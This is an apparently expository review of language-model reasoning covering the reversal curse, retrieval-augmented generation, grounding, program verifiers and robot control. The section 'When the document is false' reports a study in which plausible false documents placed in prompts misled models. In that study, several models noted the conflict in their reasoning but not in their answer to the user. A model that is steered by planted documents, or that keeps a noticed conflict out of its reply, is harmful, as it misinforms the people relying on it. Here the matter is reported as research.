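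A weaker form of the reversal curse remains. Without reasoning, GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of stored facts when asked in the original direction and 74% in reverse. Reasoning narrowed this gap from 9 points to 2. In multiple-choice form, reversed questions were no harder. These are real facts that may well appear in both orders in the training text, so the result doesn't show that GPT-5 can reverse a fact it was trained on in only one order.

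Reasoning recovered 40% to 65% of the stored facts that reasoning-trained models could not otherwise recall, and *Thinking to Recall* (2026) also reports gains from reasoning in every model it tested. The four open models in *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* (2026) often gave an outdated answer although they had stored the newer one, and adding a date to the prompt recovered the newer answer in 61% to 81% of those cases. But reasoning can't recall what a model never learned, so that information has to come from outside the model. *Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private* (2026) tested the open model gpt-oss-120B on 150,001 facts. The model used about 20 times as many tokens at its highest effort as at its lowest, but the share of facts it knew in Arabic rose by only 4.6 percentage points.

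### Retrieval-augmented generation, step by step

The usual way to supply it is retrieval-augmented generation, which Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, introduced. Their system worked as follows:

1. *Index.* A program split Wikipedia into 21 million passages of 100 words, and a neural network turned each passage into a vector.
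2. *Query.* Another network turned the user's question into a vector of the same length.
3. *Ranking.* The program multiplied the two vectors number by number and added up the results to get a score for each passage. It kept the few passages with the highest scores.
4. *Prompt.* It placed each of those passages next to the question.
5. *Answer.* A language model computed the probability of each possible answer given the question and the passage.

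The system then combined the passages:

P(answer | question) ≈ sum over retrieved passages of P(passage | question) × P(answer | question, passage)

The first factor is the passage's weight, which is proportional to e^score. An invented example shows how a poor ranking spoils the result. The question is who composed *Abyssal Melodies*, and the search returns two passages. One is an encyclopedia entry that names the composer, Uriah Hawthorne. The other is a concert review that praises Lena Marsh's performance of the piece but doesn't mention Hawthorne.

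| Passage | Score | Weight | P(Hawthorne) | P(Marsh) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encyclopedia entry | 2 | 0.27 | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| Concert review | 3 | 0.73 | 0.10 | 0.70 |

Hawthorne's total is 0.27 × 0.90 + 0.73 × 0.10, or about 32%, and Marsh's is about 53%. The system answers "Marsh", although it found the right passage and the model read it correctly. If the weights 0.27 and 0.73 were swapped, Hawthorne would win by 68% to 22%. Most current systems put all the chosen passages into one prompt instead of adding up separate answers, but the ranking still determines which passages the model receives.

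Retrieval made a large difference to early models. Lewis and colleagues built a retrieval system around a language model with only 400 million weights, and it correctly answered 44.5% of questions that people had typed into Google. A model with 11 billion weights and no retrieval got 34.5% right. Kandpal and colleagues found that models given the right Wikipedia paragraph no longer did worse on rare facts than on common ones. Three paragraphs from an ordinary keyword search also helped, most of all on questions about rare facts.

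Retrieval should also avoid the reversal curse. A search for "Mary Lee Pfeiffer" can find a page that says "Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer" as easily as a search for "Tom Cruise" can. Once the sentence is in the prompt, the model can use it to name either the mother or the son.

### Latent learning

Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues (2025) argue in *Latent learning* that the reversal curse is one case of a wider problem. The term "latent learning" comes from old experiments with rats. A rat that was neither hungry nor thirsty would explore a maze and ignore the food in it, but if it was hungry the next time, it ran straight to the food. It had learned where the food was before it had any use for that information. Lampinen and colleagues claim that models mostly fail to learn this way in training, because their weights keep information only in the form the training task needed. In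 animals, this ability seems to depend partly on episodic memory, the memory of particular experiences.

They trained small models from scratch on four kinds of task. In one, each of 4,096 codebooks assigned code symbols to 40 input symbols. The model learned to recite the codebooks and to encode messages with them, but for some codebooks it never practised encoding certain symbols. The test was to encode a message made only of those symbols.

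They then gave the model ideal retrieval. During both training and testing, the prompt included at least one record with the needed information, usually among several irrelevant ones.

| Task | What the model never practised | Without retrieval | With ideal retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codebooks | Encoding some of the symbols | Near zero | High accuracy |
| Reversals | The reverse of 200 facts | Near zero | High accuracy |
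| Facts about categories | Conclusions that follow from the facts | Fair if similar facts gave clues, otherwise lower | Somewhat better |
| Mazes | Finding objects it had only passed | Low | Better, but far from perfect |

A model also has to learn how to use what it retrieves, and whether it does depends on its training data. Some training documents for the first two tasks showed a piece of information and its use together, such as a codebook followed by a message in that code. When Lampinen and colleagues removed these documents, accuracy with ideal retrieval dropped to about 12% on reversals and 6% on codebooks. Large models have presumably been trained on many such documents, since web pages often state a fact and then use it.

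Developers could instead draw the conclusions in advance and train on them. *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (2025) reports that models can generalise better from text in the prompt than from fine-tuning on the same text, and that adding the conclusions they draw from a prompt to the fine-tuning data narrows the difference. But someone has to guess which conclusions will matter later. Storing the original record avoids that guess, provided that a search can find the record when it is needed, which is assumed under ideal retrieval.

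### Lookup tables and written notes

Memory can also be part of the model, as in DeepSeek's Engram (Cheng, Tian and colleagues, 2026, *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*). The model uses the last few tokens to look up an entry in a huge table of learned vectors. It then compares the entry with the context so far and multiplies it by a number between 0 and 1. This number should be close to 0 if the entry doesn't fit the context, so that the entry has little effect.

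Cheng and colleagues compared a 27-billion-weight model containing Engram with a standard model matched for size and computation. The Engram model scored 3.4 points higher on MMLU, a broad exam of knowledge, 5.0 points higher on a set of hard reasoning tasks, and 2.4 points higher on competition mathematics. Its accuracy at finding several items in a long text was 97.0%, compared with 84.2% for the standard model. The researchers explain that a standard model uses its early layers to piece together common phrases and names, while a lookup leaves those layers free for other work. Results were best when Engram's lookup table took 20% to 25% of the model's spare capacity, and worse when it took much more, because "memory cannot replace computation".

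Engram improves the model in general but does not directly remedy these failures. Its table comes from the same training text as the other weights, and no one can correct an entry the way they would correct a document. An entry is also a kind of prior, because it records what a phrase usually means.

Other designs try to correct the faults directly. Wang and Sun (2025), in *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, overcame the reversal curse without reversed training data by changing what the model has to predict, and special memory layers improved the result. *Self-Keyed In-Parameter Memorization for External Memory-Free Dialogue Recall in Frozen Language Models* (2026) describes a way to write facts from a conversation into a model's parameters. With 32 facts stored, five models recalled 81.1% of answers that were names but only 36.9% of descriptions, such as "a lighter shade of gray".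 The models were weakest at selecting what to store.

Agents that work for hours face the same difficulty with plain-text notes. They can't keep everything in the prompt, so many write notes to a file and reread them later. MAKER solved its million-move Tower of Hanoi with a very short note in each prompt, but people had decided what that note should contain. An agent that writes its own notes may leave out something it will need or record a wrong conclusion, which it will later read as fact.

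### When the search finds the wrong text

Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, analyse why retrieval fails before the model writes a word. A prompt has room for at most B tokens, so the retrieved passages d must satisfy

sum of length(d) ≤ B

A system that keeps only the closest matches may miss evidence that a question with several steps requires, but keeping more matches fills the prompt with weaker ones. Splitting documents into passages can also separate a rule from its exception. Suppose one passage of a company handbook ends with "Staff may carry over ten days of leave" and the next begins with "This does not apply in the first year". A search may find only the first passage, and the model will then misinform a new employee even though it read that passage correctly.

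Mohsin and colleagues cite evidence that a small paraphrase of a question can also change which passages rank highest. A model that answers consistently when given the text can then become brittle again, because two phrasings of the same question retrieve different text.

They present these limits as fundamental, but their argument for this is weaker. They say that information about the answer decays as a system retrieves more passages. An extra passage can lower the average relevance, but it can't remove information already in the prompt. Any loss must come from how the model uses the longer text, which training can improve. The token limit matters little for a question that one paragraph can answer.

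### When the document is false

Retrieved documents can correct a model's memory, but false ones can mislead it. In *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026) took 86 exam questions in psychology, economics and health that five models could reliably answer unaided. The models were GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.6-27B. For each question, another model wrote a plausible document supporting a wrong answer.

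With this document in the prompt, the models gave the wrong answer in most cases. Only about a third of the responses mentioned any conflict. GPT-5.4 and Claude most often answered from their own knowledge. Gemini and the two open models mentioned the conflict more often in their reasoning than in their explanation to the user. On an older test whose documents contain plainly false claims, the models resisted the false claims much better.

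Luo and colleagues also set realistic tasks, such as drafting an official leaflet from the false document. GPT-5.4 usually did the task and corrected the claim, while Claude more often refused. As the documents became more plausible, models went from flagging them nearly every time to about a quarter of the time. This link is partly circular because the same five models rated the plausibility, and a model that rates a document as plausible has probably not noticed what is wrong with it.

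These results look like the opposite of attestation bias, in which older models relied on their memory over a premise. Studies of conflicts between memory and text have disagreed for years, and *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) attributes much of the disagreement to the quality of the documents. Models kept their own answer 47% of the time when researchers only swapped one name for another, but they followed the false text 96% of the time when it was fluent and coherent. Next-token prediction may explain this, because an answer that comes after a well-written passage usually agrees with it.

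No fixed rule would suit every case, because a model that always relied on its memory couldn't use a newer document, and one that always relied on the document would repeat its errors. Mentioning the conflict and giving both answers works in either case, so the low rate of flagging is more worrying than which answer the models choose. Luo and colleagues didn't tell the models which source to rely on, so a simple instruction might help.

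Retrieved sources can also contradict each other. In *Exploring Knowledge Conflicts for Faithful LLM Reasoning* (2026), models received evidence both as text and as database entries. When the two conflicted, the score of the small model Qwen3-8B fell from 86 to 22 in the worse of two set-ups.

Slanted documents are harder to detect than false ones, because each may be accurate. If nearly every retrieved page about nurses uses "she", the prompt repeats the skew of the training text. A memory of facts about the applicants also could not have closed the gaps in the hiring tests, because missing facts did not cause them.

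### When the right page is in the prompt

A model can still go wrong when given a correct and relevant page. *IRB* (2026) reports that models often tried to answer questions with a false premise when the search found relevant text, even though their own knowledge showed that the premise was false. The relevant text apparently made the questions look answerable. Models did best when the search returned useless text, because they then ignored it and relied on their own knowledge. They also wrote shorter reasoning whenever they had documents.

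Many of the failures in earlier sections occurred on problems that contained all the information needed to solve them, such as the question about Alice's brother and the problems that required long proofs. The models had to draw a conclusion from that information, and another document would not have helped. For some of these problems, a calculator or a proof checker would be more useful than an external memory.

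### What is left for the three views to explain

External memory works best on the failures it was designed to fix. It supplies facts the model never stored, replaces outdated ones, and makes facts available in the direction the question needs. Answers still depend on frequency and wording, but part of that dependence moves to the search. Even the keyword search that Kandpal and colleagues used was slightly less likely to find the right passage for rare facts. Memory does little to correct errors of inference or bias in judgements about people, and it helps models carry out long plans mainly by keeping track of the current state.

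A model that can reverse any sentence in its prompt has the rule for reversal but can't apply it to facts in its weights. This counts against the strong form of the critics' view, on which the reversal curse looks like the lack of systematicity that Fodor and Pylyshyn described. Kambhampati might say that a document index only replaces approximate retrieval with exact retrieval, but exact retrieval is what a user wants for facts.

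Supporters of further training can point to GPT-5, which recalls most reversed facts and nearly closes the gap when it reasons. But the findings of Coda-Forno and colleagues suggest that the training that removed the reversal curse stored each fact a second time, in reverse, instead of connecting the two directions. Such training would therefore have to cover every fact in both directions.

The data view fits this evidence best. The order of words in the training text and the number of documents predict which facts a model will miss, and deleting documents changes its answers as predicted. The view also explains why retrieval failed in the small models that had never practised using a record. It explains recall less well. If Gemini 3 Pro has stored nearly all the rare facts but can't produce a third of them on request, counting documents explains which facts are hard to reach, but not why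 a few hundred words of reasoning can let the model recall many of them.

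## Does reasoning need grounding in tools, perception or action?

People who say that language models lack grounding may mean any of three things. A model may add claims that are not in the document it is summarising. It may have no way to test its answer, the way a programmer can test code by running it. Or it may use words such as "heavy" and "behind" without having lifted an object or looked behind one. A system can have one kind of grounding without the others. For example, a summary can be faithful to a false document, and a proof checker can confirm theorems about triangles without any contact with physical ones.

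Fidelity to a source is the easiest kind of grounding to measure. In the FACTS Grounding test, a model receives a request and a document of up to 32,000 tokens, and automated judges accept an answer only if the document supports all of it. *The FACTS Leaderboard*, which covers models up to late 2025, reports scores of 74.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 69.6% for GPT-5 and 62.1% for Claude Opus 4.5. The newer Gemini 3 Pro scored 69.0%, although it did far better than Gemini 2.5 Pro on questions that test memory and search. A model can evidently learn more facts without becoming more faithful to the text in its prompt.

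### The dictionary and the octopus

In *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad described the problem of connecting words to the world. He compared a computer that only manipulates symbols to a person trying to learn Chinese as a first language from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. The person could look up any word but would find only more Chinese words, with nothing to connect them to the things they refer to. Harnad argued that the computer's symbols likewise mean something only to the people who read them.

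Harnad also proposed a solution in which a system needs direct contact with the world for only some of its words. If it has learned to recognise horses and stripes by sight, it can learn "zebra" from the description "a horse with stripes" and then recognise a zebra when it sees one.

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller applied the problem to language models in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020). In their thought experiment, two English speakers live on separate desert islands and exchange messages through an undersea cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands, but it becomes so good at predicting the messages that it can cut the cable and impersonate one of the speakers. The octopus handles small talk easily, and it can praise the other speaker's new coconut catapult because that is how people respond to such news. Then a bear attacks the speaker, who asks how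 to make a weapon out of some sticks. The octopus doesn't know what bears or sticks are, so it can't help.

The argument behind the story has three steps:

1. Meaning is a link between an expression and what a speaker wants to communicate, which usually concerns something outside language.
2. Text contains only the expressions.
3. So a system trained only on text cannot learn meaning.

The bear example is no longer a good test, because any leading chatbot gives sensible advice about bears and sticks, having learned from the great deal people have written about both. Bender and Koller could reply that their octopus had less text to learn from, and that a model with more text will still fail in situations nobody has described. Their argument would then be a prediction about brittleness, which researchers can test.

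Another reply is that people can refer to things they can't identify. The philosopher Hilary Putnam could not tell an elm from a beech, but his word "elm" still referred to elms because other English speakers could tell them apart. A model trained on those speakers' writing may inherit the reference in the same way. This may well be right, but it doesn't help much with reasoning, since Putnam still couldn't have found an elm in a wood.

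### How much of the world is in the text?

For reasoning, the most important reply is that text reflects much of the world's structure. People write that Lyon is south of Paris and two hours away by train because of where the cities are. Representing something like a map would help a model predict many such sentences well. The philosopher Ben Levinstein, quoted in Communications of the ACM, calls such representations "abstracted hypotheses about how some components of the world work".

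The same article describes two experimental tests of this idea. Charles Jin of MIT trained a language model on short programs that control a simulated robot, together with each program's inputs and outputs. By the end of training, the model wrote correct programs for more than 90% of prompts, and a classifier could read the robot's position and direction from the model's internal state. To check whether the classifier was working these out itself, Jin changed what the commands meant. The classifier could not adapt to the new meanings, which suggests that the model had been tracking the robot.

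Bender and Koller had argued that a system trained only on Java programs could not learn to execute them. Jin's result shows that a model can learn to follow a robot's movements without a camera or a body. It is not quite a counterexample, because Jin's model was also trained on inputs and outputs, from which it could learn what a program does.

Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained a model on records of taxi journeys in New York. It gave usable routes, but the map they reconstructed from its internal state contained nonexistent flyovers and street connections. When the prompt included closures and diversions, the model proposed impossible routes. It was brittle because the journeys contained too little structure for unusual trips, though enough for ordinary ones. A driver who tried to use one of the flyovers would have discovered the mistake at once.

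### A program that checks the answer

A model that cannot perceive the world can still have a program check its plans, as in Kambhampati's LLM-Modulo. If a plan breaks a rule or misses the goal, the program returns a message, which in Blocksworld might be "Step 4 failed: block C is on top of block B". The system adds the message to the prompt, and the model tries again until a plan passes or it runs out of attempts.

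In *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (2024), Kambhampati and colleagues reported that GPT-4 solved 82% of Blocksworld problems within 15 rounds of feedback from a plan checker, and 70% of package-delivery problems. It solved only about 10% of disguised Blocksworld problems, because the checker can only reject bad plans and GPT-4 still has to write a good one.

It isn't clear how much the error messages help. GPT-4 solves about a third of plain Blocksworld problems in one attempt. If each new attempt had the same chance, 15 attempts would solve more than 99% of them without any messages. With the messages, GPT-4 solved only 82%, so it hardly ever found a valid plan for some problems, and the messages did not make up for that. *GPT-4 Doesn't Know It's Wrong* (Stechly, Marquez and Kambhampati, 2023) reported a similar result for graph-colouring puzzles, where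 the content of the feedback made little difference. The gain came mostly from having many attempts and a program that recognised a correct one. Results got worse when GPT-4 criticised its own answers instead.

Later models may make better use of a verifier's messages, but the evidence is thin. On Blocksworld with invented names, DeepSeek-R1's accuracy rose from 33% to 76% with a verifier. Three independent attempts without the messages would have a 70% chance of at least one success, only slightly lower. Real attempts are rarely independent, though, so the messages could have helped more than this comparison suggests.

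Mathematicians use the same loop with Lean. Suppose the statement to prove is

`theorem double (n : Nat) : n + n = 2 * n`

which means that adding any natural number to itself gives twice that number. A model might first propose the proof `by rfl`, which works only if the two sides are the same by definition. Lean rejects it and returns an error that includes the equation it could not match. The model might then propose `by omega`, which calls a built-in procedure for whole-number arithmetic, and Lean accepts.

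An accepted proof guarantees that the statement follows from Lean's axioms and definitions, however the model found the proof, but not that the statement means what its author intended. For Lean's natural numbers, 3 − 5 is 0 because they include no negative numbers. If someone uses them to describe a shop that has $3 and owes $5, Lean will accept a proof that the shop's balance is zero. DeepSeek-R1 made the same kind of error when it mistranslated renamed planning problems for a solver.

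A checker also has to suit the task. According to the account in Communications of the ACM, pairing a model with a checker is a poor fit for chatbots, which have to answer questions about anything. Nor can a checker of this kind tell whether the blocks on a real table are stacked as the prompt describes, because the system needs a camera for that.

### What robots add

Models that accept images as well as text still don't interpret images reliably. In Humanity's First Exam, most of their wrong answers came from misreading pictures. Robot control is a harder test, because a robot that misjudges where a cup is will knock it over.

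Most specialised robot models are vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and an instruction into movements. According to *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026), Google researchers made the first one, RT-2, by taking a language model that accepted images and training it further on 130,000 robot demonstrations, until it could output positions and rotations for a robot's gripper.

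Google DeepMind introduced Gemini Robotics 2.5, its latest model of this type, on November 10 (Parada, *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, 2026). On Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany, it moved a humanoid robot's arms and hands while a second model kept track of the whole job. The robot picked metal brackets out of bins and placed them in containers in the order the line needed. It succeeded 96% of the time, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), which adds that Google has not disclosed the number of trials. If the figure applies to single brackets and errors are independent, the robot would get 20 in a row right 44% of the time.

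智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026) reports that, in laboratory tests, success at closing a toolbox lid rose from 0% with an earlier model to 93%, and success at sweeping rubbish into a dustpan rose from 0% to 52%. Better robot training improves robot control, but neither test measures reasoning on other tasks.

General language models can now control robots too. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes a test with a simulated humanoid that has 29 joints and three-fingered hands. For each of ten tasks, a model had five practice episodes, from which it could keep only the notes and code it had written. It then attempted the task in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and details, so replaying an old solution was not enough. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 test episodes and Claude Fable 5.2 in 43.

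The results varied widely by task. GPT-6.2 Astra made no mistakes playing a toy piano, using an abacus or fitting parts onto a cart, and every model walked to its goal in every navigation episode. But in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher, only five dishes ended up in the rack, and no episode ended with any laundry in the washing machine. A model that can work out a sum and show it on an abacus presumably also knows where the plates go, so its difficulty is more likely with gripping and placing them.

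*Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, July 2026) found that how a model is connected to the robot matters as much as which model it is. When language models steered a simulated arm directly, they completed between 0% and 5.5% of kitchen tasks. They did much better when they supervised a pretrained robot model, but the robot model did better still on its own, except on tasks it could not do at all, where the strongest language models helped.

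Berman and colleagues also found that acting can help models even without training on robot data. On simple control tasks, such as balancing a pendulum, newer models were mostly no better than older ones on the first attempt, but improved much more on later attempts. Much of the newer models' progress was in revising a strategy after seeing its results.

A simulated contest called RoboColiseum comes closer to a controlled comparison. 新智元's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4* reports that researchers removed one source of information at a time. When the model wasn't told how far each movement had missed its target, its success at following instructions fell from 90% to 80%, and its average number of decisions rose from 16.7 to 35.6. Without a record of its earlier moves, it placed a block correctly in two of four layouts instead of all four, and in the failures it kept repeating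 the same move. The doubling in decisions is stronger evidence than the block result, which rests on only four layouts.

In the same contest, a model recognised a cooking pot but gripped it awkwardly until it was given a hint to hold it by the handles. 新智元 takes the episode as a sign that models lack physical common sense. But one sentence can't supply the experience of lifting pots, which suggests that the model could already grip the pot properly and had not used what it knew. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro similarly store some facts that they recall only after reasoning.

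Toropov (2026), in *Modern LLMs as robot control policies*, compared two ways of connecting GPT-6 Astra to a two-armed robot. When the model steered the robot using camera images, it succeeded on 90% of attempts at the harder of two tests. When it had to choose among ready-made movements using text descriptions, it succeeded on only 25% of attempts at the easier test. The images and the freedom to make any movement probably both helped, but the comparison can't separate their effects.

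### Learned world models or language models with tools

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, thinks systems should learn how the world works mainly from observation. People rarely write down facts that everyone can see, such as that a cup falls when pushed off a table. On the data view, a model trained on text would be weakest on these facts, which are common in video.

LeCun's alternative is a world model, which predicts what will happen after an action. Given the current state s and an action a, it computes

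next state ≈ f(s, a)

To plan, the system generates several sequences of actions, applies f repeatedly to each, and picks the sequence whose predicted outcome is closest to the goal. A language model can also describe the consequences of an action, but its training objective does not require the description to match what a camera would record.

In *V-JEPA 2* (2025), Assran, Bardes and colleagues, including LeCun, trained such a model on more than a million hours of internet video. It learned to predict missing parts of a video as abstract features instead of pixels. After further training on less than 62 hours of robot recordings, it could plan movements that let robot arms pick up and place objects in two laboratories that had contributed no training data. This is good evidence that training on video teaches a model something useful for action. But the tasks were short and the robot needed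 a picture of the goal, so the result falls well short of reasoning about an unfamiliar problem.

The opposing view is that a general model can use a robot as a tool, just as it uses a calculator. Isola (2026), in *Robot-Use Agents*, compares the model to a puppeteer. According to Isola, the usual objections are that language models are too slow, have poor spatial intelligence and don't understand causes and physics well enough. Isola thinks newer models are starting to overcome these weaknesses.

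Recent scores support Isola. On 16 tasks with a real two-armed robot, GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded 41.2% of the time, up from 19.6% for GPT-6 Astra two months earlier, according to 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026). It unfolded a T-shirt, which no model had done in 143 earlier attempts. In the index that Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) describes, GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 rank above every dedicated robot model. Speed is still a serious weakness. On the hardest tasks in one test with real robots, the top language model finished one in ten, and each success took about 30 minutes and cost $115.

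These models all train on images as well as text, and some may also have had a great deal of robot data, so their results are weaker evidence that text and tools are enough. Playground found that a language model's coding scores usually predict its robot rating, but GPT-6.2 Astra rates 382 points above the prediction, which on Playground's scale multiplies its odds of outscoring a rival by about nine. Playground believes that developers now train their models specifically for robots, though its data can't confirm this. 定焦One's *具身智能，变天了* (2026) cites a report by the bank Nomura that OpenAI has bought about 10 million hours of data on physical tasks. The models' success may therefore be partly due to LeCun's kind of data, even though they are Isola's kind of system.

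Guesses about which senses a task requires have also been unreliable. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, the designer of a set of household challenges admits he expected inserting a key and spreading peanut butter to require a sense of force, but robots learned both from video demonstrations alone.

### How to isolate the effect of experience

Checking by a program is the kind of grounding with the clearest benefit for reasoning. It removes invalid plans and proofs before anyone relies on them, as long as the problem is stated correctly. Feedback from action reduces repeated mistakes during a task, and robot data improves robot control. It is still unknown whether sensory training also makes a model more reliable when a written problem is reworded, and none of these robot tests measured it.

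The closest controlled comparison tested word learning rather than reasoning. Zhuang, Fedorenko and Andreas (2023), in *Visual Grounding Helps Learn Word Meanings in Low-Data Regimes*, trained models on text with and without matching images. The images helped the models learn word meanings, but almost only when there was little text. This fits the view that text carries much of the same information as images, at least about the meanings of single words.

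A test for reasoning would have to separate seeing from acting, and both from simply having more information. A famous experiment on kittens suggests how. Richard Held and Alan Hein (1963) put pairs of kittens in a carousel, where one walked and its movements carried the other around. Both saw much the same things, but only the kitten that walked learned to guide its movements normally by sight. Researchers could do something similar with four models that have the same design, the same basic text and the same amount of computation:

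| Model | Additional training |
|---|---|
| Reader | More ordinary text |
| Listener | Written descriptions of a robot's recordings |
| Watcher | The recordings themselves |
| Actor | The same robot tasks, with the model choosing the movements |

The Watcher would train on recordings of the Actor's robot, so the two models would differ only in whether they chose the movements. All four models would then answer written questions without pictures. Each question would be asked many times, in several equivalent wordings. Some questions would be about objects and space, and others about arithmetic or family relations.

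If the Watcher beat the Listener only on objects and space, the result would fit the data view, which holds that video supplies facts people leave out of their writing. If the Watcher also did better on arithmetic and family relations, that would be much stronger evidence that perception improves reasoning in general. If the Actor did better still, that would suggest that action helps too. If all four were equally brittle, Bender and Koller could still be right about meaning, but missing experience would not explain why a model fails when someone rewords an arithmetic problem.
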